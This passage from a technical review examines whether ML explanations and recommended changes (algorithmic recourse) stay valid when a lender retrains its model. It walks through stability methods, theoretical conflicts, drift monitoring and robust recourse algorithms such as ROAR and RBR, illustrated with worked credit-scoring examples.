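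Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method with regression, trees, boosted trees and neural networks, including a model in use at a large US hospital. On average, the sequence of models became 30% more stable and lost 2% of its predictive power. Unlike in the ensemble studies, the models were retrained as new data arrived. But stability was measured by the same distance that the method minimises. That distance may compare the models' structure or overall feature importance, so an applicant's own explanation could still change.

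When new data arrive, the method builds a whole new sequence of models and deploys only the last one. The earlier models in that sequence may not be the ones the bank actually used, so the method doesn't directly minimise the difference between the model used to refuse an applicant, whose explanation she already holds, and the one that will be used on her next application. Bertsimas and colleagues prefer this approach to picking the candidate closest to the current model because it should keep changes small over many updates.

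Keeping old data in the training set is a simpler way to limit how much a model changes. In *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP*, Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2023) studied models that learn new classes over time. Replaying old examples alongside new ones kept SHAP explanations stable in ordinary feedforward and image networks, but not in fully trained recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. Explanations were more stable in recurrent networks that leave some of their weights at random values.

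*From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) describes three ways of adapting an existing model of an industrial plant's flue gas after the data had drifted. The order of the SHAP importances stayed nearly the same with all three, although their sizes changed. The researchers take this as a sign that the importance analysis is accurate, but three updates of one model could easily share its mistakes.

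### Counterfactual training

The most recent proposal, *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026), generates counterfactual explanations while the model is still training. It penalises the model when the profiles it treats as typical of approved applicants don't resemble real people in that group. It also trains the model to resist small alterations, using half-finished counterfactuals that differ only slightly from the original. Developers can mark features such as age as unchangeable, which is meant to push the model towards features that people can act on.

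Compared with ordinary training, this training method made counterfactuals about 10% more plausible on three of the four real tabular datasets, measured by their average distance from real members of the desired class. Plausibility did not change significantly on the fourth, Adult. With age protected, the size of the change people would need to make fell by 66% on Give Me Some Credit but rose by 18% on a dataset of credit card defaults. Altmeyer and colleagues think the increase arose because more plausible counterfactuals lie further away. The protection failed on Give Me Some Credit, where the model became more sensitive to age.

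None of their five research questions concerns retraining on shifted data. A model that has learned what approved applicants really look like might change less when the data change, but testing this would require the same kind of before-and-after comparison that Meyer and colleagues made for weight decay and softplus.

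## Is a stable explanation also a useful one?

Weight decay, smoother activation functions and ensembles all make explanations change less when a bank updates its model. Researchers usually justify this stability by saying that it helps the person who receives the explanation. Meyer and colleagues write that explanation stability "implies actionability". But the invented bank example at the start showed that an update can leave the explanation unchanged and still make the advice stop working, or change the explanation while the advice still works.

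### Stable reasons and failed advice

Suppose a bank adds an applicant's ratings for income and credit history and approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant rated 4 on each has a score of 8, so the bank tells her that raising her income rating by two points would be enough. The table shows what happens to her under four possible updates if she follows the advice.

| Update | Gradient at her original application | Score needed | Her score with income at 6 | Decision |
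|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 10 | 10 | Approval |
| The threshold rises | (1, 1) | 11 | 10 | Refusal |
| Income counts only up to 5 | (1, 1) | 10 | 9 | Refusal |
| Income's weight falls to 0.99 | (0.99, 1) | 10 | 9.94 | Refusal |
| Income's weight doubles and the threshold rises | (2, 1) | 14 | 16 | Approval |

When only the threshold rises, the four common attribution methods give the same values as before, because the weights and her distance from the average applicant haven't changed. If the bank turns the score into a probability with the usual logistic curve, her two gradients shrink by the same factor, from about 0.105 to 0.045. Their order and signs stay the same, so every top-K measure still gives a perfect score.

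The cap on income is harder to spot, because the new model gives her original application the same score, gradient and threshold as the old one. The two models differ only at incomes above 5, which is where her income would be if she followed the advice. The small drop in income's weight causes trouble because advice that requires the least possible effort takes her exactly to the threshold, so almost any change against her would undo it.

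The last row shows the reverse. Her attribution has changed a lot, since income now counts twice as much as credit history, but the old advice still works with two points to spare.

All four updates fit one formula. Let f be the old model's score minus its threshold, g the same quantity for the new model, x her original features and a the change she makes. For any model whose score has no sudden jumps,

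g(x + a) = f(x + a) + [g(x) − f(x)] + a · (average change in gradient between x and x + a)

She gets the loan if the left side is at least zero. The square brackets include the effect of the raised threshold, and the last term includes the effect of the income cap. A stable attribution at x limits the change in gradient only at the start of her path. To guarantee its advice, the bank would also need limits on the brackets and on the gradient's change along the whole path. If it knew that the brackets could lower the left side by at most 1 point and that income's gradient could fall by at most 0.1, it could safely recommend raising her income by 3.33 points instead of 2.

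Stability still helps her. When only the threshold rose, the extra income left her one point short instead of three, so all her effort counted. In Meyer and colleagues' example, where the main reason switches from salary to credit score, much of the effort is wasted. A stable gradient therefore supports the claim that small improvements in the same feature will keep helping at about the same rate, but it doesn't show how much improvement is enough.

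### A conflict within a single model

Attributions and advice can conflict even if the bank never updates its model. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its scores point in a direction that leads to the outcome the person wants whenever such an outcome is within reach. It is robust if similar people get similar scores, or formally, if the attribution is continuous.

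Their running example comes from one author's attempts to get a transport card for the Dutch railways. An automated check rejects a passport-style photo if the person doesn't stand out from the background, which it tests by squaring the difference between their average brightnesses and comparing the result with a threshold. If the background is slightly darker than the person, the natural advice is to darken it further, and if it is slightly lighter, to lighten it. When the two are equally bright, either change would work. But a continuous attribution that is negative on one side and positive on the other must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the person no direction. In one test on a rejected photo, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that gave no usable advice.

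The theorem concerns changes in the input, but the argument also applies to retraining. Suppose an update makes the check measure the brightness difference from c instead of from zero. Moving c has the same effect as moving the photo's brightness difference the other way. As c passes that difference, the right advice switches from "darker" to "lighter", and an attribution that changes smoothly with the model must again pass through zero. For models like this one, a method that always gives usable advice must sometimes change abruptly after a tiny update.

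Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize recourse over robustness. They also suggest showing people all the directions that work instead of one. Near the point of equal brightness, that set would contain both "darker" and "lighter" and would barely change from one photo to the next. The conflict disappears if the approved profiles form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This is true for linear models but for few neural networks.

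### Explanations that hardly depend on the model

A bank could make its explanations perfectly stable by sending every refused applicant the same letter, with a score of 0.6 for income and 0.4 for credit history. Retraining the model would not change the letter. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the letter is only trivially robust. It contains no information about the applicant or the model that refused her.

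An explanation that is the same for everyone can still describe the model correctly. A linear model's gradient, for example, is the same for every applicant but changes when the weights do. However, it can't show one applicant that her income is the problem and another that his credit history is. So an explanation can fail to depend on the person, on the model, or on both.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in two ways whether explanations depend on the model. First, they replaced a trained image network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the explanations at each stage with the originals. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training data but does no better than guessing on new images, so its explanations should differ from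 those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to an edge detector, which highlights outlines in a picture without using any model. Plain gradients passed both tests. Some other methods gave mixed results because their maps still looked like the object in the picture, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals, which a person judging by eye could have missed.

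Later work has made the verdict on particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation tests depends on the data. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as ordinary gradients did. Researchers still use such tests, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the saliency maps changed a great deal after randomisation.

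### What makes SmoothGrad so steady?

These tests are relevant to SmoothGrad, which kept the same list of reasons for 90% of people on HELOC. Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially when the model was trained on shuffled labels, so it isn't just detecting edges in the input. But it can still become stable by discarding detail about the individual, depending on how much noise it adds.

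In a model where income helps up to a cap of 5 and makes no difference above it, the gradient is 1 for a person below the cap and 0 for a person above it. SmoothGrad's score is the share of noisy copies of the person's income that fall below the cap.

| Standard deviation of SmoothGrad's noise | Income 4, cap at 5 | Income 6, cap at 5 | Income 4, after retraining moves the cap to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
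| No noise (plain gradient) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

With the most noise, the first person's score is stable, changing by only 0.06 after retraining, but it hardly reflects that a further rise in income no longer helps her. It also hardly separates her from the person whose income is above the cap. With so much noise, SmoothGrad describes the model as a whole, because it averages the model's slope over a wide range of incomes.

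The published results don't show how much of SmoothGrad's scores this explains. On the WHO data, softplus made the gradient's lists much more stable but hardly affected SmoothGrad's, as we would expect if SmoothGrad's lists didn't depend on the detail that softplus steadies. But Ley and colleagues' 6% on HELOC, with new random starts, shows that SmoothGrad's lists can change a lot when the model changes. Perhaps networks that start from the same random values keep the same broad shape, and SmoothGrad mostly reflects that shape.

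A bank could find out more by comparing different applicants under a single model. If two randomly chosen applicants share the same top five features 88% of the time, a 90% match between the old and new models is little evidence that the method preserves what is specific to each applicant. The same 90% would be much stronger evidence if random pairs matched only 5% of the time. Stability scores would be easier to interpret if researchers reported this comparison alongside them.

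### Should an explanation change when the model does?

Whether a stable explanation is useful also depends on what it is supposed to explain. On one view, it should describe the model that made the decision and change whenever that model does, because an explanation that stayed the same after a real change in the model would be false. Adebayo and colleagues assume this view when the purpose is to debug a model, and the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" to a person also supports it.

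Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that people often also want an explanation to reflect a real pattern in the world. The argument starts from the fact that many different models can predict about equally well. Hancox-Li cites Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin's analysis of the data behind COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Among nearly equally accurate models, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. An explanation of any one of these models would be true of that model but a poor guide to the data.

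Hancox-Li calls an explanation "robust" when several at least partly independent methods or models produce it. Hancox-Li is concerned with models that exist side by side, but a series of retrained models raises the same question. Hancox-Li allows that robustness may not matter if the only aim is to explain how the current model processed someone's data. It matters when scientists use a model to form hypotheses, and when developers want to know which features to collect or combine in the next version. It also matters to an applicant refused a loan, who is likely to take the bank's explanation as a justification. She would reasonably expect a justification to rest on something true about borrowers, and might feel misled if she learned that a hundred equally good models would have led to different reasons.

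Having many good models to choose from also creates a moral hazard, because a bank can pick the one whose explanations sound best. Hancox-Li describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people judged explanations of a model that recommends whether to release defendants on bail. The participants found explanations that left out race and gender much more acceptable, although all the explanations came from the same model and matched its predictions about equally well.

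This hazard applies to stability as well. Bertsimas and colleagues' method picks each year's model to resemble those for neighbouring years. That may be good for applicants, but the models' agreement isn't evidence of a lasting pattern, because the bank selected them for it. Hancox-Li's preferred remedy is to summarise how much a feature's importance varies across the whole set of good models. An applicant could then learn that income matters a great deal in all of them, or that its importance depends on which one the bank happened to use.

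Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from people's need to plan. Someone might take a course to earn a certificate that will help her get a second job and save for a trip, and each step makes sense only if she can trust that the next will follow. They borrow from the philosopher Philip Pettit the idea of a robust good, which provides a benefit across many possible circumstances and not just the actual one. A friend, for example, would still help if helping became inconvenient. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is a robust good because its value lies in knowing that one could get a bad decision reversed if necessary. Advice that works only if the bank doesn't update its model does not provide that assurance.

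The three views disagree less than they seem to. If retraining changes the weight on income only because of a new random initialization, an explanation that is faithful to the model has to change, while an explanation of how borrowers behave should stay the same. If a rise in interest rates has made income a worse guide to repayment, both explanations should change, and the applicant's need to plan is the only reason to keep anything fixed. Even then, she needs the bank's response to her actions to stay fixed, and an explanation is an indirect way to secure that. *From Explanation to Recommendation* makes a similar distinction, proposing to treat recourse as a recommendation problem rather than an explanation problem.

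In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) look for explanations that are both stable and faithful. They build a simple model that mimics a complicated one, and choose it to match the original as closely as possible under the worst of a set of shifts in the inputs. Such an explanation should remain accurate when the population changes. But it mimics a particular model, so if the bank replaces that model, the bank will need a new explanation that is faithful to the replacement.

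### Using changed explanations to detect a shift

For a bank's own staff, a change in explanations can be useful information. A lender must wait months or years to learn whether a new borrower repays, so it can't measure its model's accuracy on this month's applicants, but it can explain the model's predictions for them immediately. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes comparing these explanations with those for the original population, using the same model for both, and calls a difference between the two sets an explanation shift.

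An analyst can use a classifier two-sample test to look for a change in the explanations of a bank's model. The analyst computes attributions for a group of earlier applicants and a group of recent ones, labels each attribution by group, and trains a second model to predict the group from the attribution alone. The analyst then tests the second model on held-out attributions. If the two groups' attributions have the same distribution, its AUC will be close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. An AUC well above 0.5 means that features now contribute differently to the bank's scores.

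Suppose income's attribution follows a bell curve in both groups, but the curve for recent applicants sits half a standard deviation higher. The best possible AUC for telling the groups apart is then about 0.64. With 1,000 unseen attributions from each group, an AUC of 0.64 would be clear evidence of a shift, because if the groups didn't differ, the AUC would fall between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of tests. With only 20 from each group, the same AUC could easily arise by chance.

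Attributions have an advantage over raw features because they leave out changes in features the model doesn't use. If recent applicants are younger but the model ignores age, a test on the raw data detects a shift, while the SHAP score for age is zero in both groups. Attributions can also reveal changes that don't show up in the predictions. The model that adds income and credit history makes the same prediction for applicants rated 4 and 6 as for applicants rated 6 and 4. If the average applicant is rated 5 and 5, however, the SHAP scores change from (−1, +1) to (+1, −1), and a test on them separates the two groups perfectly. A test on the gradient couldn't separate them, because the model is linear and its gradient is (1, 1) for everybody.

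Mougan Navarro tested the method on synthetic data and on real data, including a Stack Overflow survey and US census records on employment, travel time and mobility. Monitoring the explanations was a more sensitive indicator of changes in the model's behaviour than monitoring the distribution of the data.

The test cannot detect concept drift, the kind of shift most likely to change the main reason for the applicant's refusal from income to credit history. With the model and SHAP's comparison group fixed, attributions depend only on people's features. If the same kinds of people apply as before but a high income no longer protects them against default, every attribution stays the same and the AUC stays at 0.5. The bank will find out about the change only from repayment records. A high AUC also does not mean that accuracy has fallen, because a model can remain accurate for a new mix of applicants.

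A bank that knows something has shifted may also want to know what changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) traces a change in a fixed model's average prediction to changes in the shares of particular groups, such as the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000. It defines the groups by the branches of a decision tree. It then switches each group's share from its old value to its new one, in every combination with the others, and averages the effect on the prediction. This applies SHAP's method to population changes instead of features.

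For more complicated models, part of the change may remain unexplained, and the method measures how much. In one test, a random forest's average predicted rate of malignant breast tumours was 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. Bewley and colleagues analysed each of the forest's 100 trees and found one that left only 0.4% of the drop unexplained. An increase in the share of cases with low values of a feature called normal nucleoli accounted for most of the drop. The method explains changes in the average prediction, so it has nothing to explain when two changes cancel out, as when incomes rise and credit ratings fall by the same amount.

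### Honouring earlier advice

A bank can also honor its past advice while letting its explanations change freely. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that each recommendation stay valid indefinitely or until a stated date. An applicant who meets the conditions in time gets the loan, even if the current model would reject her. They take the idea from the United States rule against applying new criminal laws retroactively to a defendant's disadvantage.

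They also offer a variant based on the European principle of *lex mitior*, under which the milder law applies. If the bank's threshold rises from 10 to 11, the applicant who was told to reach 10 still qualifies with 10. If it falls to 9, she needs only 9. When neither the old model nor the new one is stricter overall, as when the weights of income and credit history swap, she can choose which one the bank applies. Both schemes work only if whoever gives the advice can bind the lender. An independent credit coach can't, so Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would have the coach warn clients clearly that the rules may change.

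They don't discuss what this would cost a lender, but an invented example can illustrate it. Suppose a bank earns €1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €9,000 on one that ends in default. It breaks even if 10% of borrowers default. It advises 10,000 refused applicants, and 500 of them meet the conditions before the deadline. The new model would accept 300 of these and refuse the other 200, who have a 14% chance of default. Honouring the advice to those 200 costs an average of €400 each, or €80,000 in total, which is €8 for every person advised.

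A recession would make the promise far more expensive. If the chance of default rose to 30% and the new model would reject all 500, the expected loss would be €2,000 per loan, or €1 million overall. The bank would take these losses while its other loans were also going bad, so it would need to hold money in reserve. It would also have to keep a record of each promise and be able to check old conditions long after replacing the model.

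Applicants could bear some of the burden. A cautious bank might demand more than its current model requires, set very short deadlines or stop giving specific advice. A borrower who gets a loan under outdated rules also faces the consequences if she can't repay it. The bank could reserve the right to withdraw its promise if her estimated risk passes a stated limit, but each condition like this makes the promise less useful for planning.

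The deadline determines how the bank and the applicant share the risk. A three-month promise carries little risk for the bank, but it doesn't help someone who needs a year to raise her income. The bank can more easily offer a longer promise if applicants who follow its advice are likely to satisfy the next model anyway, because it then has to make fewer exceptions.

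## How can recommended changes be made to survive retraining?

A bank can help its advice stay valid after the model is retrained by recommending somewhat larger changes than the current model requires. How much larger, and in which features, depends on how the next model might differ.

Almost all research on the question starts from one optimisation problem. Let x be the applicant's features, x′ the features after the recommended change, and f the bank's model, with f(x′) = 1 for approval. The basic recourse problem is

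minimise c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = 1 and x′ ∈ A

Here c is the cost of the change, often the sum of the absolute changes in the features, and A is the set of changes that a person could make. *Can I Still Trust You?* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) describes the two best-known ways of solving this problem. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell follow the model's gradient to the closest point that gets the desired outcome. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu's method, written for linear models, searches only features that a person can change and values that already occur in the data, so it doesn't recommend becoming younger or earning a salary that no one in the data has.

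Gradient methods cannot directly handle a strict condition such as f(x′) = 1, so they minimise a sum, ℓ(f(x′), 1) + λ·c(x, x′). The loss ℓ is large when the model's output is far from approval, and λ sets the weight of the cost c relative to the loss. A program can start with a high λ and lower it until the model approves.

### Why the cheapest advice fails so easily

If the features can take any value, the change that takes the least effort brings an applicant exactly to the decision boundary between approval and refusal, because no more is needed for approval under the current model. If retraining is as likely to move the boundary against her as in her favour, she has an even chance of refusal.

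Rawal and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a model on one dataset and computed recommendations for the people it turned down. They then trained the same type of model with the same settings on a second dataset and counted the recommendations that the second model rejected. They used bail records from 1978 and then 1980, data on school students in Jordan and then Kuwait, and the first release of the German Credit data followed by a version with its coding errors corrected. In each cell below, the first figure is for Wachter's method and the second is for Ustun's. A dash means the method found no recommendations.

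| Type of model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Students, Jordan to Kuwait | German Credit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98%, 97% | 66%, 77% | 4%, 8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100%, 3% | 100%, 90% | one case each |
| Random forest | 0.7%, 0.05% | 76%, – | 37%, 35% |
| XGBoost | 0.5%, 0% | 57%, – | 24%, 8% |
| Small neural network | 91%, 19% | 50%, – | –, – |
| Larger neural network | 0.1%, 0% | 30%, – | 0%, one case |

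Each bail figure is based on hundreds or thousands of recommendations, but each student figure is based on at most 54. The 50% for the small neural network is one student out of two.

Many of the bail rates are close to 0% or 100%, rather than the 50% we would see if the boundary moved randomly. We should expect this if the boundary moved the same way for nearly everyone, because people right on it would then end up on the same side. A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its advice will survive retraining. The logistic regression was 94% accurate on the 1978 data and its successor was 95% accurate on the 1980 data, yet almost none of the old advice still worked. Rawal and colleagues also found that direction mattered in artificial data. The advice stayed valid when they moved the average applicant one way, but a growing share of it failed when they moved the average the other way.

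Basing recommendations on a causal model of the applicants' circumstances didn't solve the problem either. When Rawal and colleagues tried this on German Credit, the corrected logistic regression accepted all 61 recommendations tested on it, but the corrected random forest rejected 96% of the 256 tested on it.

They also derive a formula for a simple case. Suppose the search ends a random distance beyond a straight boundary, and the new boundary is parallel to the old one but δ further away. If the overshoots follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/ρ, the share of recommendations that fail is 1 − e^(−ρδ). When the boundary moves by the average overshoot, 63% fail.

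A companion theorem states that costlier recommendations are less likely to fail, and Rawal and colleagues conclude that cost and safety trade off. The proof compares expected values, so the extra cost has to move people further past the decision boundary on average. Changing a feature that the model ignores adds cost without making a person any safer.

### Preparing for the worst model in a range

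Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed what they describe as the first method for making recommendations withstand a change of model. They call it ROAR, for Robust Algorithmic Recourse. It replaces the current model in the objective with the least favourable model in a chosen range:

minimise over x″ ∈ A: max over δ ∈ Δ of [ℓ(f_δ(x″), 1) + λ·c(x, x″)]

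In this formula, x″ is the cautious recommendation, δ is a change in the model's parameters, f_δ is the model after that change, and Δ is the range of changes to prepare for. Upadhyay and colleagues let Δ be either a box, which limits how much each parameter can change, or a ball, which limits the overall size of the change.

The least favourable model depends on the recommendation, so the program alternates between updating each. It finds the parameter change that would most harm the current recommendation, adjusts the recommendation slightly in the direction that best repairs that harm, and repeats until the objective settles. Adversarial training, which hardens models against manipulated inputs, is similar but considers worst-case changes to the inputs rather than the parameters.

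Suppose a bank computes the score x − 2 from an applicant's income rating x and approves anyone whose score is at least zero. An applicant with a rating of 1 would ordinarily be advised to reach 2, an increase of one point. Now suppose that retraining may move the slope and the intercept by up to 0.1 each. The worst model for her has the score 0.9x − 2.1, which gives −0.3 at a rating of 2. To be approved under that model, she needs a rating of about 2.33, which makes the required increase a third larger.

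| Slope and intercept may each move by | Rating she needs | Points she must gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 300% |

The required change grows faster than the range does, and once the range includes a slope of zero, no income guarantees a favorable decision. Kayastha (2025), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which advice fails if the range is too narrow and demands too much if it is too wide. The method itself does not determine the right width.

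Covering the worst case also takes a lot of extra effort compared with covering most cases. Suppose the two changes are independent and every value within 0.1 is equally likely. The ordinary advice then fails half the time. A rating of 2.17 fails only 13% of the time and takes half the extra effort needed to cover the worst case.

Even the meaning of "0.1" depends on how the bank records its data. If it recorded income as the difference from 2, the score would equal that difference, and allowing the slope and intercept to change by 0.1 each would require an income of only 2.11. A change in slope tilts the line around the zero point, so it affects people near that point less. Upadhyay and colleagues rescale their continuous features to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. This is sensible, but it means the range of changes they allow for depends partly on who is in the dataset.

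For neural networks and other nonlinear models, ROAR first uses LIME to fit a linear formula to the model near the applicant, then looks for a recommendation that will still work if that formula changes. The table shows the share of recommendations accepted by a model trained on shifted data, followed by their average cost. The small business loan data come from California, and the shifted data are from later years. The student data come from two schools in Portugal.

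| | German Credit, corrected | Business loans, later years | Students, other school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: Wachter | 54%, 1.02 | 31%, 3.57 | 29%, 8.37 |
| Logistic regression: Ustun | 53%, 0.85 | 16%, 1.50 | 43%, 5.29 |
| Logistic regression: ROAR | 94%, 3.13 | 98%, 3.14 | 67%, 10.88 |
| Neural network: Wachter | 47%, 0.55 | 52%, 3.78 | 48%, 10.09 |
| Neural network: ROAR with LIME | 72%, 1.83 | 97%, 4.90 | 97%, 21.05 |

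ROAR's recommendations survived far more often in every column. In Upadhyay and colleagues' own figures, the cost roughly tripled on German Credit and doubled for the neural network on the student data. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the improvement comes without a substantial increase in cost.

The business loans are an exception. With logistic regression, ROAR's advice required slightly less change than Wachter's and survived retraining three times as often. Ustun's method reached approval with less than half the change that either of them required, so Wachter's gradient search evidently recommended far more change than necessary, in directions that didn't help the advice survive. Survival can therefore depend as much on what a person changes as on how much she changes.

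The German Credit column also shows that a single failure rate means little. Rawal and colleagues found that correcting this dataset invalidated 4% to 8% of recommendations for logistic regression. Upadhyay and colleagues found 46% to 47% with the same two methods and two releases of the same dataset. The choice of features, the data split and the stopping point of the search can apparently change the rate by a factor of ten.

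For the neural network on German Credit, ROAR's advice worked under the current model for only 78% of people. The LIME formula is probably the cause, because the method guarantees nothing about the network itself. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Bayesian Recourse* that LIME may reflect the model's behaviour far from the applicant and can give a different formula each time it runs.

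Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much further an applicant must move when the recommended change is designed to survive retraining. One term of this limit is D·√(ln(1/η)/2), where D is the largest possible distance between two applicants and η is the accepted chance that the limit fails. For η = 5%, this term is 1.22·D. No applicant could have to move further than D anyway, so the limit gives very little information at that level of confidence.

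### Distributions instead of parameters

Nguyen and colleagues' method, RBR, does not use the linear formula. It needs only query access to the model, some training data, and a choice of how much uncertainty to allow. It first finds training records that the model approves, draws a straight line from the applicant to each, and locates where each line crosses the decision boundary. It then generates 200 artificial applicants around the nearest crossing and uses the model to label them. Finally, it looks for a recommendation with many approved points and few refused ones nearby.

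RBR puts a bell curve around every artificial applicant and computes the odds of refusal at a candidate point by dividing the summed height of the refused curves there by that of the approved curves. The cautious version finds the worst odds that could result if each curve moved or widened by a limited amount, then picks the candidate whose worst odds are lowest. Suppose one refused point is at 1.8, one approved point is at 2.2, and each curve has a standard deviation of 0.5. At x = 2.5, the odds of refusal are 0.45. If each curve can move by 0.1, the worst odds are 0.67, which occur when the refused curve moves closer to x and the approved one moves away. RBR would push the recommendation further into the approved region until the worst odds were acceptable or the change reached its size limit.

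Nguyen and colleagues prove that the worst case splits into a separate two-variable problem for each artificial applicant, however many features there are, which keeps the computation manageable. Solving these problems gives an upper limit on the chance of refusal over all the distributions in the allowed set. This limit does not guarantee how the next model will decide, because the current model supplied all the labels and because a program can only approximate the limit when the small problems have several local solutions.

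*Robust Bayesian Recourse* reports that its method, RBR, matched or beat ROAR and Wachter's method on the balance of cost and validity, but its tests were fairly easy. For each dataset, 100 future models were trained, each on 80% of the old data and a random 20% of the new data. On German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, this meant about four-fifths of each future model's training data was old. The new data for Give Me Some Credit was a random half of the same dataset, so that test covered only sampling variation, not dataset shift.

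*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* (2023) applies the same idea to the model's parameters. It describes the possible future models as a mixture of bell curves, one for each scenario, and allows the centre and spread of each curve to be somewhat wrong. An extension also allows the probabilities of the scenarios to be wrong, which would suit a bank that expects either a mild year or a recession but can't say how likely each is.

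The 2025 workshop paper *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* considers shifts in the training data. The user sets a limit on how far the data could move, measured by the Wasserstein (or earth mover's) distance. The method then draws many random shifts within that limit, estimates their effects with a linear approximation, and counts how often the recommendation survives. A bank may find this limit easier to set than a limit on parameters, because it can look up how far its applicants' data moved in past years. The result is an estimated probability, not a guarantee, and it depends on how the method draws the shifts. Random draws may rarely include a shift like a recession, in which many features move together.

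### Testing the neighbourhood of the recommendation

*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) describes several other methods and compares them on common tests, with results given in the next section. One of these methods, RobX, needs no description of the next model. It makes copies of the recommended features with small random changes, runs the current model on each copy, and computes a stability score, which is the average probability of approval minus the standard deviation. For example, a candidate recommendation whose copies have an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.25 scores 0.45, while one with an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.80. If the threshold is 0.6, RobX keeps the second candidate and moves the first towards a nearby training record that the model approves and that also meets the threshold.

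Small changes to an applicant's features can stand in for small changes to the model. In the one-feature example, raising the cut-off by 0.1 has exactly the same effect as lowering her rating by 0.1. If the model approves everyone with similar features, her approval can also survive a small movement of the boundary. The comparison fails when retraining changes the model in a way that no small change of input can imitate, such as turning a whole approved region into a refused one. Stability is therefore only a rule of thumb. Its threshold has no natural value, and RobX sets it separately for each dataset.

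### Certificates for bounded changes

RNCE gives a stronger guarantee under a narrower assumption. It needs full access to a neural network's parameters and a limit on how far each one may move. It replaces each parameter with an interval, such as 0.9 to 1.1 for a parameter of 1, and uses these intervals to compute a range for the network's output. If the lowest output in that range means approval, the recommendation is valid for every network whose parameters stay within the intervals. For the applicant whose score is x − 2, if each parameter may move by up to 0.1, a rating of 2.4 would give a lowest score of 0.9 × 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.06, so it would pass.

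In larger networks, interval arithmetic can give ranges that are too wide because it ignores when two quantities depend on the same parameter. If a hidden unit's value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later layer subtracts that value from itself, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. RNCE may then reject recommendations that would survive retraining and recommend larger changes than necessary.

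The more serious limitation is that the certificate covers only networks within the intervals. A network trained from a new random start will usually lie outside them, even if it makes the same decisions. The certificate is therefore much more useful for light fine-tuning than for retraining from scratch, and it does not apply if the bank changes the network's layout.

### Sampling the models a bank might train

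A bank could also train several plausible successors to its model and check its recommendations against them, as the 2025 method BetaRCE does. The user defines a space of admissible models, such as all those that the bank's procedure would produce from resampled data, other settings or other network layouts. BetaRCE starts from a recommendation made by any ordinary method and searches outwards until it finds a nearby point for which enough models sampled from that space give the desired decision.

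The guarantee is statistical. If 32 randomly sampled models all approve a given point, the standard calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 91% of the admissible models would. To reach 99% with the same confidence, a bank would need 299 models that all approve. The calculation also assumes that the bank didn't use the same models to choose the point. A search that tries hundreds of candidates on one sample will sometimes find one that passes by luck, so the bank would need to test the chosen point on a fresh sample.

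Unlike interval certificates, this approach can cover new random initializations and model architectures, and the bank doesn't have to translate its plans into limits on parameters. However, the bank must train many models, and if it trains them only on resamples of this year's records, the guarantee doesn't cover next year's borrowers. To cover them, the bank would have to find a way to represent them in the sample.

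### Covering every model that fits about as well

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2025) derives the range of models from the data. It starts from the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose loss is within ε of the lowest, and looks for the smallest recommended change that would lead to the desired outcome under every model in the set.

The true set has a complicated shape, so ElliCE approximates it with an ellipsoid:

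½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

Here θ̂ is the parameter vector of the current model, θ that of an alternative, and H the Hessian of the loss. The ellipsoid is narrow where the loss rises steeply and long where it is nearly flat. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a recommendation x has an exact formula:

lowest score = θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε·xᵀH⁻¹x)

If this is at least the approval threshold t, every model in the ellipsoid outputs an approval. The program doesn't need an inner search for the worst model, and the problem it solves is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

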